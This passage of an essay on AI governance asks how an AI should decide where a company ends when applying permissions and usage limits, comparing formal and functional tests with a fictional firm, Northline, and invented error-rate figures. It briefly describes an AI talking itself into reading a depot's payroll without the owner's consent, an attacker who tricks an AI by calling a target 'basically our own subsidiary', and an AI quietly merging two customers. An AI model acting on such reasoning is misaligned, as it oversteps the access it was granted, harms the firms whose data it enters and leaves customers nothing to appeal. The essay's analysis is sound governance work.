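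An AI can often respect several of these lines at once, because they protect different things. It can keep each company's money separate, leave decisions about the vans to their owner, and use the proper login. These accounts of a firm's boundary conflict when they give different people the authority to approve an action. For example, Northline Inc. might ask an AI to shorten the drivers' lunch breaks by changing a setting on the dispatch vendor's servers. The vendor owns the servers, but Northline decides the routes.

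### Which mistakes matter more

With a formal test, an AI can look up a company in seconds, another AI will probably get the same answer, and the customer can check it. But anyone who knows the test can reorganize to avoid it, and the register may not show who actually controls a company.

A functional test is harder to evade, but an AI may lack the facts it needs to apply it. It usually sees a customer's messages and files, but not the shareholders' private agreements. When most customers are honest, even a fairly accurate AI can make more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose the developer with the 50-agent limit has its AI review 1,050 pairs of customers. In 1,000 pairs the two companies are separate, and in 50 they are one firm evading the limit. If the AI is right about 90% of the pairs in each group, it catches 45 of the evading pairs but wrongly accuses 100 honest ones, so more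 than two-thirds of its accusations are false.

A functional test also gives an AI discretion that it could abuse. Suppose Northline Inc. wants to see the depot's payroll. An AI could reason that Northline sets the depot's delivery times and routes its parcels, that the depot is therefore part of Northline, and that Northline's permission is enough. Each step is somewhat plausible, but the depot's owner never agreed. A hacker could exploit the same reasoning by telling the AI that the target is "basically our own subsidiary".

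One answer, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted in those documents, is to use legal ownership as the test for permissions and actual control as the test for limits. Before entering a system or spending money, an AI would need consent from the company that legally owns it, or from someone with authority to act for that company, even if another firm controls the company. When applying a limit, the AI would count companies under common control together. In both cases, it would do less when in doubt. Northline Inc. might find it tedious to get separate approvals from Northline Vans Ltd, but a standing authorization would solve that.

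The legal owner's consent isn't always enough. The dispatch vendor can let an AI into its servers, but if the AI's changes would alter Northline's routes, Northline should also have a say. An AI can also cause harm by doing less. If one charity runs twenty hospitals that have to share 50 agents, some hospitals may go without help they need.

Developers could measure how well a model applies a functional test before relying on it. They could give the model the same corporate group several times, with different names and differently worded documents, and check whether it draws the firm's boundary in the same place. They could also tell it that a different boundary would make its task easier, and see whether its answer changes.

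### A presumption that companies can rebut

A test can start from a formal fact and let people disprove what it suggests, as the European Court of Justice did for parent companies in *Akzo Nobel*. The exclusions from the suspended Affiliates Rule work similarly.

Companies with the same majority owner could share one allowance of agents unless they showed that different people ran them. Companies with different owners would get separate allowances unless the developer found evidence that one directed the other. Timing could count as evidence. A firm that registers three subsidiaries the day after it reaches its limit would need a better explanation than one that has had them for ten years. Similarly, the evasion principle in *Prest* applies only to people who already owe a duty.

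The chance to rebut an accusation could remove most of the errors in the earlier example. Suppose 90 of the 100 honest pairs can prove that they are separate, while 5 of the 45 evading pairs fool the reviewers. The shared limit would then apply to 40 evading pairs and 10 honest ones, so it would be wrong for one pair in five instead of more than two in three. But someone would have to review 145 files. These figures are invented. A presumption does much worse if honest companies can't get the documents they need. For example, a start-up may not be able to make a minority investor reveal who owns the investor.

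As in *Akzo Nobel*, the burden of proof should generally fall on the group. People at the developer, not the AI, should decide disputed cases and write down their reasons. Hydari and Muzaffar use "rule debt" for what builds up when companies move their decision rules out of managed systems and into instructions for AI agents, where the rules may have no owner, version history or record of testing. An AI that quietly decided to treat two customers as one would add to this debt, and the customers would have nothing to appeal against.

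If Northline's vendor passes some of the routing to another company's agent, Northline may still be accountable to its customers for late parcels. An AI that isn't sure whom to ask about an unusual change could therefore start with the firm accountable for the result.

### Choosing the test by purpose

Courts already draw the line differently for different purposes, as the competition cases did. People who write rules about AI could do this deliberately. The choices in this table are suggestions, not existing law:

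| Rule | Purpose | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay one company's debts with another's money | Protect creditors | The registered company |
| Don't set prices jointly for competitors | Keep decisions independent | Who would decide separately without the AI |
| Don't enter a system without permission | Protect secrets and decisions | The legal owner's consent, and that of any firm whose decisions the AI would change |
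| Run at most 50 agents for each customer | Keep any one group from commanding too many | Common control, presumed from ownership |
| Publish a safety plan if revenue is high | Match duties to means | Revenue, counted with affiliates |
| Report dangerous incidents | Reduce danger | The model, whoever owns it |

If a duty is attached to the model, nobody has to work out where the firm ends. Whoever holds the model has the duty, so splitting or selling the company doesn't remove it. New York partly does this by requiring a new filing when a model changes hands. But some duties can't be attached to a model, because they concern how an organization behaves. A duty to protect employees who report safety problems, for instance, has to bind whoever employs them.

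Choosing the test by the rule's purpose also makes the outcome less predictable. Many rules have more than one purpose, as California's revenue threshold does, and someone who wants a particular result can pick the purpose that produces it. An AI that had to work out a rule's purpose during a task could do the same. The rule's author should therefore write the test into the rule. An instruction to stay out of Northline's systems could name Northline Inc., Northline Vans Ltd and Northline's account on the dispatch vendor's servers. That list would go out of date if Northline changed vendors, so the AI should ask before entering any unlisted system that Northline appears to use.
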